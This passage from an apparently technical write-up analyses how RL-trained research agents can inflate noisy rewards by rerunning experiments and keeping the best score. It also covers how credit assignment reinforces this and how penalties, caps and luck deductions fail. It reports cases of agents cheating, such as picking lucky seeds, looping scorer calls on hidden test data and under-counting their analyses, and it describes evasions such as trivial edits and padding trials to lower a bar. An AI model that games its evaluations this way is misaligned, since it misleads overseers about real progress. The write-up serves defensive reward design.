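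For an agent that keeps its best score, a rerun is worthwhile if its expected improvement exceeds ρδ, the points the agent usually earns in the time the rerun takes. This is the stopping rule with c = ρδ. Suppose the agent usually earns 70 points in an hour, so ρ is 1.17 points per minute. A second run planned in advance adds 0.56 points on average, so it is worthwhile only if it takes less than 29 seconds, or 0.8% of the episode. If the agent instead decides after seeing the first score, the limit is 1.7 minutes after an unlucky 68 and 1.5 seconds after a lucky 71.5. Retraining a model rarely takes so little time, but scoring the same model again may. If scoring contributes 0.7 points of noise, a second scoring adds 0.39 points on average, more than the 0.19 the agent usually earns in ten seconds.

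In the NanoGPT task, the deduction for time can exceed the bonus for reaching the target. A program earns 10 minus its loss, plus a bonus of 5 for reaching the target and a further amount for going below it. A typical successful attempt earns about 6.7 points before bonuses. Tian and Yang leave the bonuses out of the rate that sets the deduction, so a script that trained a second model in the hope of reaching the target would lose roughly another 6.7 points for the extra time, while narrowly reaching it would add little more than 5.

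This protection would weaken if the reward started from a higher zero, because the charge would fall. If only points above 65 counted, the agent would earn 5 points per hour, and a second run could take up to 6.8 minutes and still be worthwhile. The charge would also fall if the reward were the improvement on the best score so far, because improvements become rare as the search goes on, which lowers the average reward per hour. Late in Safdar and Saadeldin's first search, when a rerun might have gained more than an average experiment did, a rerun of typical length could have been worthwhile despite such a charge.

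Parallel runs are the third case, because δ is elapsed time. An agent with enough hardware can train eight models in the time it takes to train one, and gain 1.42 points without increasing δ. MiniMax's training includes a reward for finishing quickly relative to other attempts, which is meant to encourage parallel work. Such a reward would discourage sequential reruns but not parallel ones, so a designer who wants to restrain both has to penalize compute use as well.

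### Short sessions with lasting records

If a session has time for only one run, the agent can't rerun anything within it, but it can still collect many draws across sessions if the leaderboard persists. Suppose the leaderboard keeps the best score, each session's reward is the leaderboard score when the session ends, and the agent submits the unchanged 70-point method once per session. After 30 sessions, the expected leaderboard score is 72.0, one point higher than after one 8-hour session with four runs.

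Each resubmission adds little to the expected record, and the twentieth raises it by only about 0.02 points, but training can still reinforce resubmitting if the agent has nothing better to submit. Discounts and time penalties do little to prevent this, because the agent has to submit something in every session anyway. A resubmission replaces another run of similar length, so it doesn't make the session longer.

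Tian and Yang's system keeps a lasting record of this kind. Each episode consists of one program, but a store of up to 1,280 earlier solutions persists throughout training. On MLE-bench, a valid program that scores higher than everything in the store earns a bonus of 0.5, which is large because most scores lie between 0 and 1. The agent usually sees one of the best stored programs in its prompt and could return it unchanged. Suppose that program doesn't fix its own seed, and the store holds N earlier scores of it and no higher score from any other program. The new copy then sets a record with probability 1/(N + 1). After 128 copies, the expected bonus for the next one is 0.004, or 0.4σ in the running example, where σ is 1 point, or 0.01 on this scale.

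Copying a known program also avoids the risk of the −10 penalty for failure. For a new program with a 1% chance of failing, that penalty lowers the expected reward by about 0.1, ten times the run-to-run noise in the running example. An agent might therefore learn to return known programs simply to avoid failures, and it would then receive the record bonus whenever a copy set a record by luck. This follows from the reward formula, but Tian and Yang do not report that their agents did it. They prompt the agents for a better solution, and the published examples from those agents contain real changes.

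An auditor who looks for reruns within each session would find none in such a system. The relevant n is the number of times a method has run since the record was last cleared, across all sessions and agents that share the board. A harness can keep the stored programs and still prevent the build-up by rerunning the record holder with a new seed at the start of each session and using the new score as the one to beat. With the 70-point method as record holder, the score to beat would then average 70 at the start of each session, whatever its luckiest score had been.

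## How credit assignment reinforces the decision to rerun

Even when rerunning raises the expected reward, training makes it more common only if the decision to rerun receives a positive average advantage. An agent that can redraw the noise in its scores and keep the best result gets a higher reward on average by rerunning than by running once. Noise that the agent can't redraw slows learning without biasing it toward rerunning. How quickly training reinforces the decision to rerun depends on how much else varies between episodes and on *credit assignment*, the division of an episode's reward among the actions that led to it.

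### Noise the agent can and cannot redraw

Suppose the reward is R = f + ε, where f is the quality of the work and ε is noise. At a decision with history h, the noise adds this term to the policy gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\varepsilon\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h)\right]=\sum_a \nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid h)\;\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\mid h,a]$$

The probabilities of the actions add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0. The noise term in the expected gradient is therefore zero if the noise has the same average after every action, as it does when the scorer makes one fresh run of whatever the agent submits. The noise then makes training take more episodes, but on average it doesn't favor any action.

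If the agent can run its method four times and keep the best score, the noise averages 1.03σ (κ₄) after that decision and 0 after a single run. Keeping the best score turns zero-mean noise into a systematic error, so the noise term now pushes towards rerunning, and collecting more episodes only makes the push clearer. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) proves that for REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, zero-mean noise leaves the gradient correct on average and adds variance that shrinks with the number of episodes. It also proves that averaging over more episodes doesn't remove a systematic reward error that changes the gradient.

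The agent can't exploit the choice of test questions by repeating an experiment exactly, but that choice favours some methods over others, and training can steer the agent towards those methods.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether a faulty pass/fail verifier merely slows learning or can reverse it. In their model of GRPO, the answer depends on

$$J = P(\text{pass}\mid\text{good}) - P(\text{pass}\mid\text{bad})$$

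Accuracy rises if J is positive and falls if J is negative, and the amount of noise affects only how fast it changes. When a 3-billion-parameter model was trained to write Python programs with artificial errors added to the verifier, accuracy switched between rising and falling at J = 0, as predicted.

That result assumes one verdict per program. Suppose a judge passes 90% of good programs and 20% of bad ones, so J is 0.7. Suppose also that each verdict is independent and one pass is enough. A bad program then passes 59% of the time in four submissions and 91% of the time in eleven, more often than a good program submitted once. If the agent submits everything eleven times, J falls to 0.09, so resubmission also weakens the incentive to write good programs. An incomplete set of unit tests normally gives the same program the same verdict every time, so resubmitting it unchanged doesn't help.

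### Two habits that pay only together

Rerunning until lucky consists of two habits: making several runs and reporting the best one. The table shows the 70-point method's expected reward for each combination of these habits when the reward is the reported score.

| | Reports the mean | Reports the best |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| Four runs | 70.0 | 71.0 |

Rerunning and reporting the best score increase the reward only when the agent does both, so an agent that has to learn both will improve slowly at first. Suppose it reruns in 10% of its episodes and, when it has several scores, reports the best one 10% of the time. Rerunning then raises the expected reward by only 0.10 points, compared with 1.03 if it always reported the best score. A gain a tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many episodes to distinguish from noise. As the agent does either one more often, the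 other increases the reward more. Once it reports its best score half the time, rerunning adds 0.51 points.

If the harness keeps the best score, the agent doesn't have to learn to select it, so rerunning is worth the full 1.03 points from the first episode. Training then reinforces rerunning even if the agent is replicating honestly and reports all four scores.

### A worked example with group-relative training

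*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which gives episode i in a group of G episodes the advantage

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Every action in the episode receives this same value.

Suppose an agent runs its experiment once in half of its episodes, and in the other half runs it four times and keeps the best result. It tests a different idea in each episode, and the true scores of these ideas have a standard deviation of τ. The episodes with reruns earn 1.03σ more on average, whatever τ is. But when τ is much larger than σ, that gap is hard to see, because most of the difference between any two episodes comes from the ideas.

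| Spread of ideas (τ) | Run-to-run noise (σ) | Gap in points | Gap in group standard deviations | Episodes until the gap is two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 1.03 | 0.03 | 14,000 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.03 | 0.33 | 150 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 11 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.02 | 11 |

The last column is approximately 15(τ/σ)² + 11 and is calculated assuming that episodes are independent and that reruns are equally common for good and bad ideas. Two standard errors is a convenient mark that the algorithm doesn't use. Training adjusts the policy after every group, and the count indicates roughly when the steady push towards reruns begins to outweigh random variation in the updates.

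These numbers are small by the standards of current training. Si and colleagues used groups of 256 episodes for one task and 128 for the other, so with ideas 3σ apart, one or two groups would be enough. Chambon and colleagues sampled 16 programs per problem and used about three problems in each of 10,000 training steps, for a total of about 480,000 programs. Even the 14,000 episodes in the top row would be about 3% of such a training run. Neither system let its model rerun anything, so the comparison is only one of scale. It also assumes that what the agent learns about rerunning on one task carries over to others.

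### Small noise and similar ideas

The bottom two rows of the table have the same gap in standard deviations, although the noise differs by a factor of 100. Dividing by the group's spread causes this. When every episode uses the same idea, only run-to-run noise separates the rewards, and the division enlarges it to the usual size. If an agent's ideas have converged, as they did in one of Si and colleagues' tasks, training could therefore strongly reinforce reruns that raise the score by a hundredth of a point.

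Several papers describe this enlargement in settings without reruns. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which concerns recommendation systems, notes that the squared advantages in a group always add up to G − 1, however small the differences between the rewards. If seven rewards in a group of eight are equal and one is slightly higher, the higher one gets an advantage of 2.47, the same as a single success alongside seven complete failures. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower limit on the error in GRPO's gradient, and this limit is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. If the noise stays the same, halving the standard deviation of the rewards quadruples the limit.

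Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model with and without the division, using a learned reward model whose scores are noisy and often close together. Leaving out the division raised the trained model's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on a general-instruction benchmark and from 61.1% to 68.1% on a creative-writing benchmark. Leaving it out made little difference on mathematics problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards. This fits their explanation that the division does harm when noise makes up much of the spread.

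Chambon and colleagues also subtract the group's average without dividing, partly so that a single timing fluctuation doesn't get too much weight. In the running example, this makes the push towards reruns proportional to the gap in points, so the push with σ = 0.01 is a hundredth of what it is with σ = 1. But its direction stays the same, so leaving out the division protects against trivial noise but not against noise of a point or more.

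Another option is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which usually covers many tasks. If that standard deviation is 10 points, the average advantage of a rerunning episode in the third row of the table falls from 0.51 to 0.05. This wouldn't help in a system that trains on a single prompt, like Si and colleagues', because the group is then the whole batch.

A designer could also change the small constant that many implementations add to the group's standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Setting it to 3σ reduces the gap between rerunning and single-run episodes from 1.02 to 0.26 when all ideas are the same, while advantages in a group with a spread of 30σ shrink by only about a tenth. This requires knowing σ for each task. All three remedies may work less well than these figures suggest, because common optimisers rescale updates by their recent size and could partly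 restore a push toward rerunning that is small on every task.

### Credit for an episode and credit for a decision

In an episode with scores of 69.4, 71.2, 69.8 and 70.1, the last two reruns did not improve on the best score, but whole-episode credit assignment gives them the same credit as the rerun that scored 71.2. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) criticises GRPO for failing to distinguish between steps in an episode.

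The weakness matters most for an agent that reruns only after a bad score. Suppose it makes a second run whenever its first score is below 70 and keeps the better one. Episodes with a second run then average a reward of 70.17, and episodes without one average 70.80. Reruns appear to lower the reward by 0.63 points because they happen only in episodes that started badly, but each one actually raises the reward by 0.96 points on average. An auditor who compares average rewards with and without reruns would wrongly conclude that reruns lower the reward, and should instead compare episodes with similar first scores.

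Whole-episode credit still moves the policy in the right direction on average, but inefficiently. After a bad start, rerunning gets an average advantage of −0.32 points and submitting gets −1.28. Both are negative, so the policy shifts towards rerunning only because submitting is penalized more. If the agent rarely submits after a bad score, few updates penalize submitting, and most make rerunning less likely.

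Step-level credit compares the two actions directly. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) introduces a method, GiGPO, that searches finished episodes for *anchor states*, situations that occurred more than once, and compares the actions that the agent took there. In the notation of *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026), the advantage of step t in episode i is

$$\hat A_{i,t}=A_i^{\text{GRPO}}+\omega\,\frac{G_{i,t}-\mu_s}{\sigma_s+\epsilon}$$

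where G_{i,t} is the reward that followed the step, μ_s and σ_s are the mean and standard deviation of such rewards for all steps taken from state s, ϵ is a small constant, and ω sets the weight of this part. GiGPO outperformed GRPO by more than 12% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, and by more than 9% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Designers of long research tasks therefore have good reason to consider it.

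Comparing actions that start from the same code and the same first score removes the differences between ideas from the estimated gain of rerunning. If half of the visits to a state lead to a rerun, this gain reaches two standard errors after about 5 visits when the first score is 69, about 17 when it is 70, and about 80 when it is 71. These counts are the same whether ideas differ by 3σ or by 30σ. The model would therefore learn to rerun sooner after low scores than after higher ones.

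A penalty that stops indiscriminate reruns can fail to stop this selective habit. Suppose each rerun carries a penalty of 0.6 points. An agent that always makes a second run loses 0.04 points per episode on average. An agent that follows the stopping rule reruns only when its first score is below about 69.65, which happens in 36% of episodes, and gains an average of 0.20 points per episode. A designer who tests the penalty only on agents that always rerun could therefore wrongly conclude that it works.

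Anchor states may be rare in research tasks. An agent doing a household task returns to the same room repeatedly, but a research agent writes new code in every episode and sees scores such as 69.37, so two episodes will rarely reach exactly the same state. A trainer can create matching states by saving an episode after its first score and continuing it several times from there. A learned value model, which predicts the final reward from the history so far, could also generalize from one score to similar ones. *DeepSeekMath* omits such a model because it is typically about as large as the policy and is hard to train when only the end of an episode receives a reward.

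Step-level comparisons can also favor rerunning. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* notes that GiGPO's advantages are sensitive to small or unbalanced groups. Suppose a trainer continues an episode five times from a first score of 69, and the agent submits immediately in four continuations and reruns in the fifth. If the rerun returns 69.01, it gets a step-level advantage of about 1.8, the same as if it had returned 72. If it returns 68, the agent keeps the 69, all five rewards are equal, and every advantage is zero. As long as the agent keeps its best score and the reward doesn't penalize the extra run, this comparison can never give the rerun a negative advantage.

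Rewarding intermediate results can reinforce rerunning even when no run gets a lucky score. *DeepSeekMath* describes a variant called process supervision, in which each step gets its own reward, normalised across the group, and an action's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards that follow it. Suppose a designer used every run's score as such a reward, and the runs in a group averaged 60 with a standard deviation of 10. Each run of the 70-point method would contribute +1, so running it four times would give the first launch an advantage of +4, even if all four runs scored exactly 70.

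Episode length also affects how strongly reruns are reinforced. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out that GRPO's original objective divides each response's contribution by its length, so a long failure receives a weaker penalty per token (word fragment) than a short one. An agent that reruns after bad scores makes its unluckiest episodes its longest, so those episodes would receive weaker penalties. The division also weakens the reinforcement of long episodes that end well, so its net effect could be to encourage or discourage reruns. The paper found the same division in all five open-source implementations it examined of PPO, another common algorithm. Chambon and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing by a fixed 32,768 tokens instead.

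### What selection needs to begin

Training can only reinforce what the agent already does at least occasionally. In Rad and colleagues' model, a behaviour with zero initial probability stays at zero. For a behaviour with probability p and an advantage gap Δ over the alternative, the model gives a rate of change of

$$\dot p=\eta\,[p(1-p)]^2\,\Delta$$

where η is the learning rate. If Δ stays constant, growing from 1% to 50% of episodes takes about 8 times as long as growing from 10% to 50%. Starting from 0.1% takes about 76 times as long. A real language model shares parameters between situations, so reruns learned on one task could appear on another sooner than this model predicts.

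If only 1% of episodes contain reruns, 85% of groups of 16 contain none and so provide no comparison. At that rate, with ideas 3σ apart, the gap takes about 3,600 episodes to reach two standard errors, instead of 150.

Honest replication is probably the most common source of the first reruns, since developers want research agents to replicate results. An agent that replicates well would therefore produce many reruns, which a harness that rewards the best score would reinforce.

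Rad and colleagues also found that when several kinds of correct answer earn the same reward, their model of training converges on the one that was most common at the start. If this holds for graded scores, then when reruns and new ideas earn about the same reward, the agent could converge on whichever it chose more often at the start. A designer could then influence the outcome by starting from a model that explores widely and reruns little.

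Once every episode contains four runs, the advantage of rerunning disappears from the training data, because the group's average has also risen by 1.03 points. An auditor who examines only the last groups would find that episodes with reruns score no higher than average. The advantage is visible earlier in training, or when some episodes are limited to a single run.

### Selection without intent in human science

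*The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) argues that poor research methods can spread among honest scientists. Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that the variation affects their success, and that offspring inherit it. Laboratories meet these requirements because their methods differ, some methods lead to more publications, and students learn their methods from successful laboratories. Reinforcement learning also meets them, because episodes differ in whether they contain reruns, reruns can affect the reward, and the updated parameters carry the rewarded behaviour into later episodes.

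Their simulation contains 100 laboratories that never cheat. Each laboratory tests hypotheses, of which 10% are true, and can publish a new finding only if the result is positive. It has a power W, the chance of detecting a true effect, and an effort e between 1 and 100. Its false-positive rate is

$$\alpha=\frac{W}{1+(1-W)\,e}$$

More effort reduces false positives but slows the laboratory down. At each step, the oldest laboratory in a random sample of ten closes. The laboratory with the highest total pay-off in another sample of ten founds a new one, which copies the founding laboratory's methods with occasional small changes.

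With power fixed at 0.8 and effort starting at 75, selection drove effort towards its minimum over a million steps. At these settings, the formula gives a false-positive rate of 5% at the start and 67% at minimum effort, which would raise the share of new positive findings that are false from 36% to 88%. Effort fell without any laboratory planning it, because careless laboratories published more and so more of the new laboratories copied them.

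Replication slowed the decline in effort but did not stop it, even when half of all studies were replications and a laboratory whose result failed to replicate lost 100 times the value of a publication. Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the model independently and confirmed most of its results. They also found a coding error in the simulations where laboratories could change how often they replicated. With the error fixed, replications rose to nearly 100% of studies for a time, because journals in the model accepted every replication and careless ones took little work. Effort still collapsed, and Smaldino and McElreath's correction (2023) left their original conclusions unchanged.

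The simulation is an imperfect parallel to training, and the differences mostly favour the designer. In the simulation, carelessness saves time, so careless laboratories produce more studies as well as more positive results. Rerunning until lucky takes extra runs, so penalising each run discourages it. A laboratory in the simulation also gains as much from its hundredth new finding as from its first, whereas each additional rerun adds less than the one before.

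The simulation also selects the top performers, while an ordinary policy gradient optimises the average. In a simplified version of the model with frequent replication, careful laboratories could have higher average pay-offs than careless ones, but the highest pay-offs still went to careless laboratories that had escaped detection. Training on average pay-offs would favour care under those conditions. Methods that give extra weight to the best episodes, such as the one in *Frontis-MA1*, would be closer to the original model.

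The largest difference between training and science is that a training system can rerun every submission before rewarding it. Smaldino and McElreath consider it implausible that other scientists could replicate every published study several times, so some careless laboratories always escape detection.

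## Counting runs in the reward

If fresh runs would take too much compute, a designer can keep the agent's best score as the reward and account for the number of runs the agent made. The designer can penalize each rerun, cap the number of runs, or subtract the gain that luck alone would give. All three methods require a reliable count of runs and a definition of what counts as one.

### A charge, a cap and a deduction

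The table shows what the agent earns on average with the 70-point method if it fixes its number of runs in advance and keeps the best score.

| Rule | 1 run | 4 runs | 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score, no correction | 70.00 | 71.03 | 71.77 |
| Charge of 0.2 points per rerun | 70.00 | 70.43 | 68.77 |
| Cap of four runs | 70.00 | 71.03 | Not allowed |
| Best score minus σκₙ | 70.00 | 70.00 | 70.00 |

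The penalty for each run discourages a long series of reruns but leaves the first few worthwhile, as the earlier comparison of penalties showed. A cap on the number of runs has the same weakness, since ten runs still allow 61% of the gain from a hundred. To halve the gain from a hundred runs, the designer would have to set the cap at about six.

Experience at Anthropic supports this. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes teams of Claude agents that looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The agents could send predictions to a remote scorer as often as they liked, and they found several ways to cheat, including picking lucky seeds. Capping submissions suppressed the cheating only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical cap, the agents used their submissions more carefully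 and still cheated in the same ways.

Ten submissions in 300 hours is one every 30 hours, and a training run in this project took less than two hours. An honest agent would therefore get a score for only a small fraction of what it could try. The observation is only a rough guide to how tight a cap on reruns has to be, because the researchers give no figures for individual caps and some of the cheating, such as recovering hidden labels from changes in the score, did not involve reruns.

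A cap on submissions also works only if the agent can't score its own runs. An agent with labelled validation data can rerun privately and submit only the best run. Wen and colleagues removed all labels from the agents' working environments.

### Subtracting expected luck

The best of n runs of an unchanged method averages μ + σκₙ, so subtracting σκₙ brings the expected reward back to μ, whatever n is. This requires the right count and the right σ. If the agent makes n runs, the harness counts m, and the designer's estimate of the noise is σ̂, the luck left in the reward is on average

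$$\sigma\kappa_n-\hat\sigma\kappa_m$$

Suppose the agent makes 16 runs and σ is correct.

| Runs counted | Luck left in the reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | +1.77σ |
| 4 | +0.74σ |
| 8 | +0.34σ |
| 16 | 0 |
| 100 | −0.74σ |

Declaring sixteen runs as four leaves a gain of 0.74σ, which is more than the gain from a second run. If the count is too high, rerunning lowers the reward.

Errors in σ matter about as much. If a designer estimates σ from ten test runs, the true value could plausibly be 1.8 times the estimate, and 44% of the gain from rerunning would then remain. If the estimate is 20% too high, the best of eight runs earns 0.28 points less than a single run. Correlation between runs also makes the deduction too large. At ρ = 0.5, eight runs gain 1.01 points, but the deduction is 1.42.

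Even with the right count and σ, the deduction cancels the gain only if the agent can't use its scores to decide when to stop. Suppose the agent may make up to 16 runs. It stops after the first if that score is above 70, and otherwise makes all 16. When it stops after one run, its reward averages 70.80. When it makes all 16, its reward averages about 69.97 after the deduction, because sixteen runs almost fully make up for one bad score. The expected reward is therefore 70.38, a gain of 0.38 points. Fixing the number of runs in advance removes this gain, as it does when the reward is the mean.

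If the harness has every score, rewarding the mean would work better than rewarding the best score minus expected luck. With four runs, the mean has a standard deviation of 0.50 points, compared with 0.70 for the corrected best score, and the mean doesn't require an estimate of σ. Subtracting expected luck is mainly useful when only the best score and the number of runs are available.

### Why the agent should not keep the count

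If the reward used the agent's own count of its runs, an agent that made 16 runs and reported one would keep the full 1.77 points. Training would then reinforce under-reporting as well as rerunning.

Agents' counts are unreliable even without that incentive. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, had coding agents analyse datasets and report one compelling finding. On data from a well-known minimum-wage study, an agent based on GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 analyses and corrected its p-value for them, from 0.027 to 0.70. When the researchers repeated the task on random subsamples of the data, the agent's counts ranged from 6 to 194. In 200 runs on data with the treatment shuffled, the counts ranged from 12 to 1,252.

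Much of this spread may be real, since an agent tries different things depending on what it sees. But the agents also applied their corrections inconsistently. On simulated data with no true effects, three of the four models corrected nearly all of their significant findings, and the fourth corrected 58%. The agents never returned the corrected p-value as their headline result.

The environment should therefore count the runs and store the count where the agent can't change it. Wen and colleagues stored their important logs outside the agents' working environments, though they did so to prevent accidental deletion.

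An environment's design can also prevent an accurate count of runs. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) describes a leaderboard for open problems that stores a submission only if it improves on the agent's best score. This does little harm if an unchanged solution always gets nearly the same score, but with noisy scores it would hide most of the reruns. Sixteen submissions of the 70-point method would set an average of 3.4 personal bests, including the first submission. An auditor who counted the stored entries would mistake 16 runs for three or four, and a deduction based on that count would typically leave at least 0.74 points of luck in the score.

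Gunsilius and colleagues correct for selection without counting runs. They rerun the agent on many random subsamples and record how often it chooses the same analysis, both overall and when the result looks at least as favourable as the original. They divide the second rate by the first and multiply the reported p-value by this ratio. In one simulation without true effects, the agents' own p-values were significant in 98% of datasets, while the corrected test rejected the null hypothesis in 5.1%.

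That correction took 640 replays of the agent for each finding. An auditor might accept that many for an important result, but it would be far too many to run for every training episode. The ratio would also go out of date as training changed the agent.

### What counts as a run

A run should count whenever the agent could have used its score to decide what to keep. This rule is stricter than counting finished jobs or launched scripts.

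Aborted runs are the easiest to miss when counting. *Auto-Research Agent on MSA Organization to Improve Protein-Protein Complex Structure Prediction* (2026) caps an agent at 60 submissions to a program that predicts protein structures. Invalid inputs and failed predictions don't count, and a submission that succeeds after internal retries counts once. A rule like this is safe if a failed attempt returns no score.

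Counting only finished runs would not be safe when training runs print intermediate scores. Suppose the score halfway through training has a correlation of 0.8 with the final score, and the agent aborts every run that isn't in the top quarter at halfway. On average, it needs four launches to finish one run, and that run scores 1.02 points above the method's mean. This is almost exactly the gain from taking the best of four finished runs, but the harness would record only one run.

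A harness that automatically drops bad runs can introduce a similar error. When Jain and Linares check a result on new seeds, their software drops any run whose best training loss is more than twice that of the original run, so that a shortage of computing power doesn't distort the average. If the method itself sometimes causes a run to fail, the rule could remove those failures too and make the method look more reliable than it is.

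One script can also contain several runs. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent based on GLM-5.2 that wrote a program to call the scoring service in a loop. The program tried different decision thresholds and kept those that did best on the hidden test data. These were different settings rather than reruns, but a loop over seeds would look the same from outside the script. The service's log recorded 128 calls, which a count of launched scripts would have missed.

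Counting at the scorer also has a gap, because it omits anything the agent scores itself. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), an official command records each submission's score, and the agent is told that local runs do not count. This seems reasonable there, since the command reruns the evaluation and a lucky local score doesn't carry over. If the agent submitted a trained model instead of code, however, a lucky result could come from the uncounted local runs.

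Picking the best checkpoint from one training run falls between reporting a single run and picking the best of many. If an agent picks from 30 checkpoints whose scores have a pairwise correlation of 0.9, the expected gain is 0.65σ, a little more than from picking the better of two independent runs. Counting the checkpoints as 30 runs would deduct 2.04σ, and counting them as one would deduct nothing. It is simpler to decide before training which checkpoint will count, for example the last.

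Software can easily recognise exact copies of code. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a monitor has to approve an agent's code before the evaluator will score it, and any edit requires a new approval. A harness with this arrangement can detect when an agent submits the same code twice. This would catch plain reruns, which made up 26 of the study's 39 confirmed cases of cheating, but an agent could still evade the check by making a trivial edit.

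Parallel agents that share a leaderboard, like the five agents working on each problem in Chen and colleagues' study, need a common count of runs. Suppose five agents each run the 70-point method four times. If we take the best of all twenty runs but subtract only the luck expected from four, the score is still 0.84 points too high on average. Chen and colleagues point out the same bias in their own headline comparison with human researchers, where the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods.

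### An acceptance bar that depends on the search

Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, built a count into a search loop and worked out how the search could exploit it. A language model proposes trading strategies, and software tests each one on past prices. The score is the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns. When the best of a hundred strategies is picked by score, its score tends to overstate how good it is, an effect called the winner's curse.

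The loop therefore accepts a strategy only if it beats the best so far and clears a bar,

$$B=\sqrt{\hat V}\;K(N)$$

where N is the number of trials so far, V̂ is the variance of their scores, and K(N) is a close approximation to κ_N. The bar is an estimate of the best score that luck alone would produce in N trials. At the end, the loop checks the accepted strategy against the final bar, and if the strategy fails, the loop reports that it has made no certifiable discovery.

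Because the bar depends on the search's own trials, mediocre ones can lower it. Suppose the next trial scores exactly the average of the previous N. The sum of squared deviations stays the same while its divisor rises from N − 1 to N, so √V̂ falls by a fraction of about 1/(2N). The trial also raises K(N), but K grows only like √(2 ln N), so the rise is a fraction of about 1/(2N ln N). The net effect is

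$$\Delta\log B\approx-\frac{1}{2N}\left(1-\frac{1}{\ln N}\right)$$

which is negative once N is 3 or more. If 30 average trials follow 30 ordinary ones, the bar falls by about a fifth. An agent could thus get a strategy accepted by padding the record with dull variations, which Gençay calls variance dilution.

Gençay proposes two defences, a floor under V̂ set in advance from earlier searches and a bar that can never fall. In a test on twelve recorded searches, a script that added 30 near-average trials lowered the unprotected bar by a median of 0.18, in units of the Sharpe ratio. With the floor, the median fall was 0.05. The second defence leaves a small incentive to avoid bold ideas, because an unusual score can raise the bar permanently.

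The main experiment consisted of 53 searches with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, most of them about a hundred trials long. One of the 37 searches with a bar led to a reported discovery, while all 16 searches without a bar led to a reported strategy. When Gençay tested the selected strategies on later data, every 95% confidence interval included zero, even for the one strategy that had cleared the bar.

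These results support the bar's rejections but don't show how often it would reject a good strategy. The intervals were too wide to rule out a moderate advantage, and Gençay did not include any strategy known to work. The bar also saved compute, since a version that stopped once the bar had stayed at or above the best score for three trials in a row ended after 8 or 9 trials.

By one measure, a hundred trials amounted to only 6 to 8 independent ones. The bar still uses the full count, which makes it stricter than necessary. Gençay keeps the full count because many near-copies would reduce both the effective number of trials and the variance, so a bar based on the effective number would be even easier to lower.

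The study ran a search loop in finance and didn't update the models on their results, so it can't show what a reward with such a bar would select for. Its lucky results also came from trying different strategies on the same past prices, and the software rejected exact copies before testing them. There is only weak evidence that a model responds to the loophole. When GPT-4.1 could see a bar that was able to fall, 69% of its candidates were near-duplicates, compared with 65% when it could not see the bar, but each figure is the median of three searches. A policy trained over thousands of episodes would have many more chances to find the loophole.

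The same problem would arise if a designer subtracted expected luck using a σ estimated from the agent's own scores. The agent could then raise its reward by adding runs that all score about the same. Measuring σ separately on frozen code, as Jain and Linares' harness does, prevents this.

### Honest replication and wide search

The main objection to counting runs is that it also penalises good research. Detecting a one-point improvement takes 21 runs of each method, so an agent penalised 0.2 points per rerun would lose 8 points to confirm it.

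Corrections for the number of trials can also discard real findings. Gunsilius and colleagues looked at 49 simulated datasets with a true effect on which the agent had reported the same analysis. The agent had corrected for 18 tests in 40 of these cases and made no correction in the other 9. Its results remained significant in 30 cases, compared with 39 under the replay method.

A deduction that treats every new idea as another chance to get lucky penalizes wide search too heavily. Suppose an agent tests 16 different ideas once each. Their true scores average 70 with a standard deviation of 1 point, and σ is also 1. The best measured score averages 72.50, but the idea behind it has an average true score of 71.25, so the fair deduction is 1.25 points. Subtracting σκ₁₆ takes off 1.77 points. A deduction based on the spread of all the scores, as in Gençay's bar, takes off 2.50 and leaves 70.00,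 the same average reward as testing one idea, so the agent would have no reason to search.

The reward could instead penalize only repeats of unchanged code, which would make wide search worthwhile again. But this would penalize every honest replication and miss near-duplicates. In Gençay's full-length searches, 42% to 69% of the candidates in a typical search, depending on the set-up, had returns that almost matched an earlier candidate's, although none was an exact copy. A harness could compare results instead of code, but it would then also penalize small improvements that are real.

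Another reply is to stop penalizing replication when the agent reports all its scores. The harness groups the runs of each method and rewards the agent with the mean score of the submitted method's runs, so the agent gains nothing by picking a lucky run. A designer can combine the two replies by penalizing repeats of unchanged code only when the agent asks for its best score to count. Both depend on a log that the environment keeps.

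An agent that isn't penalized for repeating an experiment still isn't rewarded for it. If repeats take up turns that the agent could spend on new ideas, training may remove them even without a penalty. A designer who is able to do some fresh runs could instead reward accuracy, by deducting the squared difference between the score the agent reports and the average of the fresh runs. Leaving aside the noise in the fresh runs, an agent that reports a single run loses 1 point on average. Reporting the mean of four runs reduces the loss to 0.25 points, while reporting the best of four increases it to 1.55. The deduction therefore rewards averaging repeated runs and makes reporting the luckiest one worse than not repeating the experiment at all.

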